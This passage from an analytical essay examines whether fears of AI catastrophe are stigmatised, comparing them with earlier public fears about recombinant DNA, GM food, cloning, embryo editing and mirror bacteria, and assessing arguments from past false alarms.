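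Government actions can be read either way. O'Sullivan notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues answer that the same order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including its provisions on present harms.

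Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose a newspaper used to run ten articles a month on AI, all about present harms, and now runs thirty, half of them about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 100 to 50 percent, but the number of such articles has risen from ten to fifteen. Critics who say talk of extinction distracts from present harms can cite the share, while their opponents can cite the number. To show a distraction, critics would have to estimate how many articles on present harms the newspaper would have run without that talk. Claims about laws and research grants need the same kind of estimate, and a survey experiment cannot supply it.

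People who make the charge also want opposite things. *Nature* wanted governments to act on the risks of today's AI. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues likewise complain that other risks get less attention than extinction, but they worry mainly that frightened politicians will pass strict rules.

### "Doomers" and "cults"

These charges also affect the reputation of anyone who admits to being worried. In the 2000s, "doomer" meant someone who expected an oil shortage to end industrial civilisation. It is now both shorthand for a position on AI and an insult. Welborn (2026), in *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist*, shares an article by Jordan Schachtel that divides the debate into doomers "who believe in unproven theory" and people "who are grounded in reality". Yet Schachtel's realists accept that engineers must test and monitor AI, and sometimes restrict it. Many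 so-called doomers want much the same, at least to start with, so the label makes the two sides look further apart than they are. Even Coxon dislikes the word "doom" because he thinks it sounds exaggerated.

Comparisons with religion are common too. Andreessen called the movement against AI risk a cult, and Bareis and colleagues find "quasi-messianic" conviction in some of the articles they reviewed. Religious believers and people who fear AI may both predict catastrophe, claim to understand something that outsiders don't, and ask for great sacrifices, but so may an epidemiologist who warns of a pandemic.

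A fairer test of the comparison with a cult is how believers respond when they are wrong. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues described a small group near Chicago who expected a flood to destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954. When it didn't come, several members decided their faith had saved the world and began seeking converts. AI researchers have mostly changed their forecasts because the technology improved faster than they expected, which is how forecasters should behave. The comparison would be stronger if predicted dates for a catastrophe kept passing and the same people postponed them without becoming less confident.

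It is hard to measure whether the stigma keeps researchers quiet. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the association with science fiction as one reason people might take the risk less seriously than they should. It recommends checking whether AI researchers feel comfortable giving their honest views to each other and the public. Yampolskiy reports that after he co-wrote a paper on how someone might build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted the authors because they feared for the field's funding. Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely.

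Not all of these cases involve stigma. A researcher may keep quiet to protect a grant, obey a contract or avoid embarrassing an employer, even if nobody would think less of them for speaking. Hubinger's public estimate suggests that such a view no longer carries much stigma at Anthropic. A researcher there might be more hesitant to say that the danger is nonsense.

### "Deniers"

Cohen later wrote *States of Denial* (2001), about how people and governments avoid facing atrocities and suffering. Societies can underreact as well as overreact, and some people who fear AI accuse their critics of denial.

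Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, a definition he adapted from one of climate change denial. He reserves "denier" for people who reject even the risks of existing systems. He calls those who doubt the danger of superintelligence "skeptics", because he accepts that the evidence for that danger is weaker. He also lists insults aimed at people who worry about AI, including "paranoid", "technophobic" and "fearmongers".

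He then explains the sceptics' views largely by their shortcomings. He says some lack expertise or have the wrong kind, some haven't read the literature, and some would lose money if the public took the risk seriously. For others, the thought of a superior machine may hurt their self-esteem. He also suggests that people who doubt the theory of evolution are more likely to doubt AI risk, citing only one web page. All of this repeats the genetic fallacy, this time against the sceptics. He finds it hard to imagine that an intelligent person could study the best literature and remain unconvinced, which almost rules out the possibility of an informed critic.

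His appeal to consensus has the same weakness. He cites broad agreement in the AI safety community, but most people who join a field devoted to preventing a danger already believe in it. When critics reply that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that majority opinion does not settle facts. The comparison with climate change is also weak, because climate scientists have more than a century of temperature measurements, while AI researchers disagree widely about the risk and have no superintelligence to measure.

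Besides questioning motives, Yampolskiy sorts the objections into six groups and answers many of them, though he dismisses some by doing little more than naming them. He describes the sceptics as very smart and ethical people, and says that doubt kept early AI researchers from promising too much. He also admits that he would benefit if his own field grew. To get around the biases of both sides, he proposes juries of scientists from other fields, whose only job would be to weigh the evidence for a particular claim.

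## Earlier fears about biotechnology

Biotechnology has provoked fears of escape and replacement since the 1970s, long enough to see how most of them turned out. People have worried that engineered microbes would spread disease, that modified crops would contaminate food and give a few companies control of farming, and that scientists would copy or redesign human beings. Some of these fears faded within ten years, while others are still nearly as strong as when they began.

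### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice and hamsters. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists who treated viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

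By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline. Scientists who heard about such work at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to investigate the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, asked laboratories worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Because *E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, the new DNA might spread among people, animals and plants. Berg and the others wrote that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated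 risk", since hardly any data existed. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the pause.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end a pause in some recombinant DNA research. Several lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. Most participants agreed that research should resume with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk.

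| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria, if it makes nothing dangerous | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
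| High | Changes that could make a dangerous microbe more harmful | Airlocks, showers, treatment of waste and outgoing air, rigorously tested bacteria |

Berg and colleagues considered some experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make harmful products. They admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted strict standards at the start, which scientists would tighten or relax as they learned more. This approach let research continue before anyone could measure the danger, but it relied on early mistakes being small enough to correct.

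The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 might still survive a one-litre spill. Scientists therefore had to use physical barriers as well as weakened bacteria.

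Erwin Chargaff, a Columbia University biochemist whose measurements of DNA had helped lead to the discovery of the double helix, thought the whole approach was wrong. In a 1976 letter to *Science*, "On the Dangers of Genetic Meddling", he wrote that people can stop splitting atoms or using aerosols, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". According to the Luxembourg magazine *forum* (2015), he believed scientists had twice mistreated a nucleus, first by splitting the atom and then by working out the chemistry of heredity. Time's *Doomsday* quotes him asking whether anyone had the right to counteract "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years" to satisfy a few scientists' ambition and curiosity.

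Chargaff had found the weak point in the Asilomar principle, because a committee that tightens its rules after an escape may be too late. But his warning matters only if the escaped organism survives and multiplies. In tests, unmodified bacteria outcompeted their modified relatives unless conditions favoured the added gene. An added gene for antibiotic resistance can help a bacterium spread in a hospital that uses that antibiotic, so the 1974 letter was right to single out resistance.

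### A city decides

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In June 1976 a local weekly warned of "biohazards", and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long feuded with Harvard, called public hearings. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, he warned in a press release of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". He also asked whether this was the answer to Dr Frankenstein's dream.

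At the first hearing, on 23 June, he told the scientists that most people in the room were laypeople and that they should "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records the exchange. A residents' committee wrote to a newspaper that a nuclear accident would at least be quick, while an accident with DNA might bring a lingering and painful end. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt, which it later extended by three months. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the halt covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment.

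The council also set up a review board of citizens, among them a public health nurse, a doctor and a former councillor. They heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25 more. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Vellucci pressed for a ban and lost. According to The Harvard Crimson, he then joined the rest of the council in voting for the ordinance that permitted the work. The city required each institution to write a manual of its procedures. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

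Scientists were less polite to one another. Time reports that James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called critics of the research "kooks" and "incompetents", and that the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis offered to drink recombinant DNA to show it was safe. In March 1977, protesters took over the stage at a National Academy of Sciences forum about bacteria and chanted "We shall not be cloned".

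### How the fear of escape faded

The NIH relaxed its guidelines within three years. The revision of January 1979 greatly eased the rules for the K-12 strain of *E. coli*, according to the introduction to the diary of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recounts that he had struggled so long to get the revision through that a spoof telegram from the Vatican announced "Habemus regimen recombinatum", a play on the announcement of a new pope. A further revision in January 1980 lowered the physical requirements for some K-12 experiments. About 80 percent of all studies used that strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, and none became law.

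By the end of 1977 scientists had carried out more than 250 studies without any sign of harm. That record alone could not have justified the change, because it ruled out frequent accidents but not rare catastrophes. If each study had a 1.2 percent chance of causing visible harm, 250 studies in a row would still show none about 5 percent of the time (0.988^250 ≈ 0.05). The early studies had also taken place behind barriers. Biological evidence mattered more. Experts on infection agreed that K-12 cannot settle in a normal human gut and that a small piece of foreign DNA would not make it cause disease. Scientists also found signs that similar combinations of genes arise in nature.

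The later record is a better test, because laboratories have since done a vast number of such experiments with ordinary precautions, and the cancer epidemic that Pollack feared has not happened. But scientists still argue over experiments that could make flu viruses spread more easily, which are similar to those that Asilomar put off. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, told The Harvard Crimson that the fear was both overblown and underblown, because almost everyone worried about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. The Soviet Union was secretly engineering bacteria as weapons in those years.

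In October 1982 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Humulin, human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. Junod (2007), the agency's historian, calls it the world's first recombinant DNA drug. Until then, diabetics had injected insulin from pigs and cattle. In 1985 the FDA approved growth hormone made with the same feared technology. Doctors had just discovered that the product it replaced, which came from the glands of dead people, had infected some patients with a fatal brain disease.

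The dispute over recombinant DNA was mainly about risk. Scientists ranked experiments by danger rather than rejecting them all, and most people changed their minds as evidence came in. There were some signs of stigma. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, "genetic engineering" had such dystopian overtones by 1973 that a medical magazine promised its readers "No Brave New World but Brand New Medical Potentials". But patients did not shun insulin made by engineered bacteria. One objection remained that safety data could not answer. In 1980 the leaders of three American religious organisations wrote to President Carter that genetic engineering raised questions about the fundamental nature of human life.

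### Genetically modified food

In May 1992 the FDA announced that it would regulate most genetically modified (GM) foods like any other food. Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, wrote to the *New York Times* that if companies wanted to sell people "Frankenfood", perhaps it was time to "gather the villagers, light some torches and head to the castle". He was partly joking, but campaigners and newspapers took up the word. It lets people condemn all GM foods at once without having to show that any particular one is harmful.

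Some European shoppers bought genetically modified (GM) food willingly at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes. They labelled it clearly and charged less for it than for ordinary purée, and it sold well. The same year the British government, which had called beef safe, admitted that the fears about it were probably right. That autumn American soya arrived in Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so nobody could choose between them. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reported in 1999 that his experiment was too flawed to support the claim. Supermarkets were already removing GM ingredients by then, and they also dropped the purée.

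After October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM crop for more than five years, though it never passed a formal ban. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the Union had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it from the farm to the shop. The halt ended in May 2004, after the new rules had come into force, when the Union approved a sweetcorn for import. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay was unjustified.

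People feared contamination because pollen blows between fields and grain mixes in lorries and silos. In 2000 US campaigners found taco shells containing StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals. Companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested the blood of people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink's new protein had caused them. But the episode showed that the companies could not keep the maize out of human food as they had promised. A Bavarian beekeeper went to court over traces of GM maize pollen in his honey, and in 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that honey containing any such pollen needed approval as a GM food.

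Opponents also feared that a few companies would control farming. In 1998 an American seed company and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. Campaigners called it "Terminator", and Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, promised in 1999 not to sell it. In 2004 Canada's Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Percy Schmeiser, a farmer in Saskatchewan, had infringed Monsanto's patent by saving and planting herbicide-resistant rapeseed that had turned up on his land. The court did not make him pay the company anything. Someone could object to such patents without thinking the food is tainted, and could accept the GM papaya that public researchers developed to save Hawaii's crop from a virus.

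In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. The committee also compared disease in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with disease in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no differences in long-term patterns that it could attribute to GM food, though the comparison could miss a small effect because the two populations differ in many other ways. But the committee also found that weeds had become resistant to the herbicide used with many GM crops, and that national figures did not show that GM crops had made American yields rise any faster.

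### Opponents who would not weigh the benefits

Whether the public would listen to such evidence depends on why people object. *Publics' Opinions About Biotechnologies* (Fischhoff and Fischhoff, 2001) reviewed the surveys of the time. In a 1996 survey of seven uses of biotechnology, Europeans were most favourable to genetic tests for inherited disease and drugs from modified bacteria, and least favourable to food. Depending on the use, 36 to 74 percent considered it morally acceptable. Supporters generally acknowledged potential problems, and opponents acknowledged potential benefits. Fischhoff and Fischhoff concluded that most people had not stigmatized biotechnology so thoroughly that they would ignore a use that offered them a good deal.

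According to the same review, Europeans came to see biotechnology as less useful and less morally acceptable between 1997 and 2000, but their ratings of its risk hardly changed. Something other than risk may therefore have been driving opinion.

For *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed more than 800 Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income. They asked respondents whether they opposed genetic modification and whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks from allowing it". Sixty-four percent were opposed, and 71 percent of these opponents, or about 45 percent of all respondents, wanted GM food prohibited whatever the benefits.

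The absolute opponents were more easily disgusted in general than the others, and more disgusted by the thought of people eating GM food. Disgust predicted who wanted legal restrictions, even after the researchers controlled for how people rated the risks and benefits. Scott and colleagues concluded that arguments about risk would not persuade many opponents.

People may not mean "no matter what" literally. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people who call a value absolute often give way when asked to think of exceptions. An absolute opponent of GM food might reconsider if a GM crop were the only way to save a starving child. Some respondents in Scott and colleagues' survey may also have refused to concede anything because they saw it as a chance to vote against the industry. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated parts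 of that study in *What lies beneath?* (2017) and argued that fear explained absolute opposition better than disgust did. If they are right, these opponents may be more open to reassurance than Scott and colleagues thought.

In July 2016 Vermont began to require labels on GM food. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018) that opposition to GM food then fell by 19 percent in Vermont relative to the rest of the United States. Labels don't change what is in the food, but they let people avoid it, so some of the hostility was evidently a reaction to having no choice.

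GM food meets the tests of stigma better than recombinant DNA does, at least in Europe. Many people reject all GM food, whichever gene it contains and whoever developed it, and they see even a trace of pollen as contamination. In 2002 Zambia's government refused American maize that might be modified, although more than two million Zambians needed food aid. Its president called the maize poison, but officials also feared losing exports to Europe, so the refusal was partly economic. The stigma does not extend to every use of genetic modification. Cheesemakers in Europe and America use an enzyme from modified microbes with hardly any protest. European farmers feed their animals imported GM soya, and shops do not have to label the meat.

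Genetically modified (GM) crops did well outside Europe and now make up more than 90 percent of American maize, soya and cotton. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In 2018 the European Court of Justice decided that the rules for GM crops also cover gene-edited plants, in which breeders alter the plant's own DNA, sometimes without adding any from another species.

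In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to loosen those rules. The compromise distinguishes plants by how much breeders have changed them, which the term "Frankenfood" does not. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as ordinary plants, and companies will have to label the seed but not the food. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides stay under the strict rules, and organic farmers may not use any gene-edited plants. The new rules apply only two years after the law comes into force, so growers in 2026 still have to treat gene-edited plants as GM crops.

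### Dolly and the wisdom of repugnance

Dolly the sheep was born near Edinburgh in July 1996. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute announced her birth the following February. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an udder cell from a six-year-old ewe. They did this with 277 eggs, of which 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer to surrogate mothers, and one became a live lamb. Many biologists had doubted that an adult mammal's cell could produce a clone, and Dolly's birth raised the possibility that people might be cloned the same way.

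Within days, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked a commission of experts for advice. The commission reported in June 1997 that trying to create a child by cloning would be unacceptable for the time being, mainly because it would be unsafe. Few people disagreed, since the technique had produced only one lamb from 277 eggs.

Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher at the University of Chicago, thought this missed the point. In his 1997 *New Republic* essay "The Wisdom of Repugnance", he wrote that revulsion is not an argument, but that in crucial cases it expresses "deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He asked whether anyone could fully explain what is wrong with incest between a consenting father and adult daughter, or with eating human flesh. He thought there was something wrong with anyone who demanded such an explanation before condemning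 these acts. He argued that people recoil from human cloning because they sense that it violates something they rightly hold dear.

The main objection is that people have felt the same revulsion at things they later accepted. In Gallup polls, 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94 percent did in 2021. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is a poor basis for law because societies have repeatedly used it to marginalize Jews, women, gay people and others. Kass acknowledged that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he did not think this was always an improvement. But he still needs a way to tell wise revulsion from prejudice. If he relies on reasons to do this, those reasons justify the conclusion and the revulsion adds little. Without any such test, a segregationist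 could have used the same argument against interracial marriage.

Kass also gave reasons for opposing cloning. He feared that cloned children would grow up overshadowed by the life of the person they were cloned from, that parents would treat a child they had designed as a product, and that family ties would become confused when a mother gave birth to her own genetic twin. Defenders of cloning replied that identical twins share their genes without losing their individuality, and that many parents already try to make their children resemble themselves. Evidence about actual families could partly settle these arguments about harm. A more modest version of Kass's view survives the objection. It holds that strong and widespread revulsion is a reason to stop and look for arguments before going ahead.

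Governments began acting against human cloning while philosophers were still debating it. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature the first binding international ban on cloning human beings. Britain passed a law against it in 2001. The US House of Representatives voted for a ban twice, but the Senate never did, because senators disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. Kass led President George W. Bush's bioethics council from 2001, and a majority of its members wanted a permanent ban on cloning to produce children and a four-year halt to cloning for research. In 2005 the United Nations voted 84 to 34 to adopt a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity.

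Nobody has shown that they cloned a person. A company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never offered proof. Scientists in China cloned two monkeys in 2018, so the technical barrier is lower than it was. Public opinion has moved only a little. Gallup found in 2001 that 88 percent of Americans considered human cloning morally wrong, and more than two decades later fewer than a fifth considered it acceptable. Animal cloning has found small markets among breeders, who clone prize animals, and pet owners, some of whom pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone a dead dog. The FDA concluded in 2008 that meat and milk from cloned cattle, pigs and goats were as safe as any other.

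Human cloning meets some of the tests of stigma. People reject it as a whole, and many would still do so if the method were perfectly safe. The taint also spread to medical research that shared the name. In a 2002 *Science* article called "Please Don't Call It Cloning!", three senior American scientists asked colleagues to use another name for making cells to treat disease. But most people give up nothing by refusing to clone a child, so there is little chance to see whether they would still refuse if it required a sacrifice. For someone who accepts Kass's reasons, rejecting cloning is a moral conclusion, and it becomes a stigma only when it extends to cells in a dish because their name is similar.

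### The first gene-edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 because people without a working copy are resistant to the most common forms of HIV. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent infection at conception by washing the sperm, so the twins did not need the edit to be born without the virus. The edits did not match the natural variant that gives resistance, and one twin seems to have kept a working copy of the gene. The girls could pass any changes on to their children.

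Scientists had argued for years over whether such editing could ever be right, but almost all agreed that this case was wrong. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years in December 2019, by which time a third edited child had been born. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a worldwide pause in making gene-edited children. Each country could later allow particular uses after a public debate. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none clearly permitted it.

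The public is less opposed to it in principle than those laws suggest, and many people judge it by its purpose. In a Pew survey a few months before the twins became known, 72 percent of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would otherwise be born with. Only 19 percent thought so if the aim was to make the baby more intelligent. The scandal also did not discredit gene editing in adults and older children, which does not affect their descendants. Britain and the United States approved the first such treatment, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023.

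The dispute over heritable editing was therefore mainly about risk and consent, with a moral line drawn at designing children to order. Hospitals have kept to the pause, but not every company accepts it as permanent. In late 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe enough to use for preventing disease.

### Mirror life

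In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, as hands do. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Chemists can already make some reversed molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly.

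The scientists feared that a mirror bacterium would be hard for other living things to stop. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and the reversed shapes might not set off a defence. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could then multiply in soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the work.

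Most food on Earth has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but the authors argued that it might not starve, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness and ordinary *E. coli* can live on them. They accepted that much remained uncertain and estimated that nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least ten years. They wanted scientists not to make mirror life, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

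The case against creating mirror bacteria is Chargaff's argument about irreversible release, with a more specific reason why the organism would survive. The 1974 letter asked for a pause until scientists had tested the danger, which they could do with weakened bacteria. Building even a weakened mirror bacterium would require most of the knowledge that the researchers warning against it want nobody to acquire. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules.

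Scientists discussed the warning at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the first meeting, and again in Paris that June and in Manchester in September. The restraint has so far depended mainly on researchers and funders. It shows little sign of stigma, because the scientists who issued the warning want work on mirror drugs to continue and have said what kind of evidence would change their minds. Scientists disagree about where to stop. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror versions of enzymes, has argued against halting research on the molecules. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machinery cells use to build proteins. It would let chemists make mirror drugs much more cheaply, but it would also be one of the largest missing parts of a mirror bacterium.

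## Whether the comparison with biotechnology holds

The fear of superintelligence has much in common with earlier fears about biotechnology. Scientists who worked with recombinant DNA were among the first to warn about it, and Baltimore (2017), in *Asilomar*, calls the 1975 conference he helped to organise a landmark in the social responsibility of scientists. Hinton and Bengio have likewise warned about a field they helped to found. Chargaff's point that nobody can call back a new form of life would also apply to a program that had copied itself onto computers around the world. Kass felt that human cloning crossed a boundary, and some critics of Moravec and Sutton feel the same about machines replacing humanity. Opponents of GM food distrusted Monsanto much as most Americans now distrust the heads of AI companies.

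### From Joy's essay to the anniversary of Asilomar

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) treated genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines from individual atoms and molecules) as a single problem. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves, so one robot or engineered germ could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and protected information, while a small group might misuse the newer technologies with little more than knowledge, which people can copy freely. He thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

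Joy called for "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up the most dangerous research. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, together with the 1972 convention that bans them. In his account, the United States realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so its own research would end up arming others. The example is less encouraging than he thought, because the convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly went on developing the weapons after signing it. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be even harder for the newer technologies, because their commercial and military uses are difficult to separate.

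AI researchers also met at Asilomar, in February 2009, 34 years after the biologists. Horvitz and Selman (2009) write in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they chose the site partly for its associations, but that "the symbolism stops there". In 1975, biology was moving fast and a pause was already in force, while the AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing. The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen, and it suggested explaining to the public why such outcomes were unlikely. Selman says in *Intelligence Explosion* that, five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

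The Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in January 2017 for researchers, entrepreneurs and other invited guests. Its *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes small groups looking for basic principles everyone could accept, and the conference produced 23. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that this approach lets the people who build a technology define its dangers, while the public hears about them afterwards. They point out that participants at a follow-up meeting in 2000, many of them organisers of the original Asilomar conferences, had already concluded that the model no longer worked for biotechnology. In the participants' view, opinion had polarised, companies had too much money at stake, and assurances about containment had not answered the ethical objections to GM food.

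Blue and Hogan also note that the AI researchers reversed the order. In 1974 the pause came first and gave scientists time to write rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* requested a six-month pause in 2023, six years after the principles, and no major laboratory observed it. Most recombinant DNA researchers depended on public grants, which the NIH later made conditional on following its guidelines. No comparable funder could pressure the AI companies.

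More than 300 people came to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting, according to Clark's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025). They discussed AI mainly as a tool that biologists could use or misuse, not as something that might escape control. The historian Luis Campos told them that people remember 1975 in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, and as an elite's attempt to avoid regulation. *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the anniversary, is closest to the last view, arguing that self-regulation protected scientists' freedom for a while but "has engendered reactive distrust". The campaign group GMWatch, for example, was suspicious of the new meeting's funders and its rules for journalists. Most participants in 1975 had agreed on a single statement. In 2025 a recommendation needed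 the support of only a tenth of those attending, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025).

### The argument from past false alarms

Andreessen's complaint that new technologies regularly set off panics suggests a reassuring argument:

1. The fears about biotechnology resembled the fears about AI.
2. The fears about biotechnology proved unfounded.
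3. A fear that resembles unfounded ones is probably unfounded too.

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, compared recombinant DNA with AI in detail. She wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, and now leads the AI Impacts surveys. In both cases the danger was new, the reasoning was speculative, and a single mistake might do too much harm for anyone to learn from it. She found two large differences. The biologists worried about experiments they could already do, while the AI risks lay fifteen years or more ahead. Eminent biologists also led the effort to address the risks in 1975, while AI researchers seldom did so in 2015. Both differences have since shrunk, so the two cases are now more alike.

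Some of the fears about biotechnology proved justified. Grace concludes that the dangers the scientists at Asilomar tried to avert were "close to non-existent", but she means accidents with recombinant bacteria. As some people had feared, the Soviet Union deliberately misused biotechnology, someone altered the genes of children in 2018, and a few seed companies gained a great deal of power over farmers. Reviewers found no sign that GM food harms those who eat it. The record is therefore reassuring about accidental epidemics and unsafe food, but less so about how people choose to use a technology.

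Grace adds that a scientist could have urged caution in 1975 without thinking disaster was likely. Suppose experts give ten separate warnings, each of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Even if every estimate is right, there is a 35 percent chance that no catastrophe happens (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), so ten cases without a catastrophe would do little to discredit the experts.

The step from biotechnology to AI is the weakest part of the argument. The fear of an epidemic was wrong because of the biology of *E. coli*, which has no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence. The argument still has some force against fear that rests only on a feeling, because new, uncontrollable things frighten people whether or not they are dangerous, which makes alarm poor evidence of danger. It has much less force against Carlsmith's premises, which people can examine one at a time.

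### Precautions and survivors

Someone who favours caution could answer that the epidemic never came because scientists took precautions. Grace doubts the precautions would have been enough, because the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their makers believed. She also imagines a laboratory that lets an organism escape about once a month until new rules halve the rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the rules prevent half of them, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, the rules only delay that by about a month.

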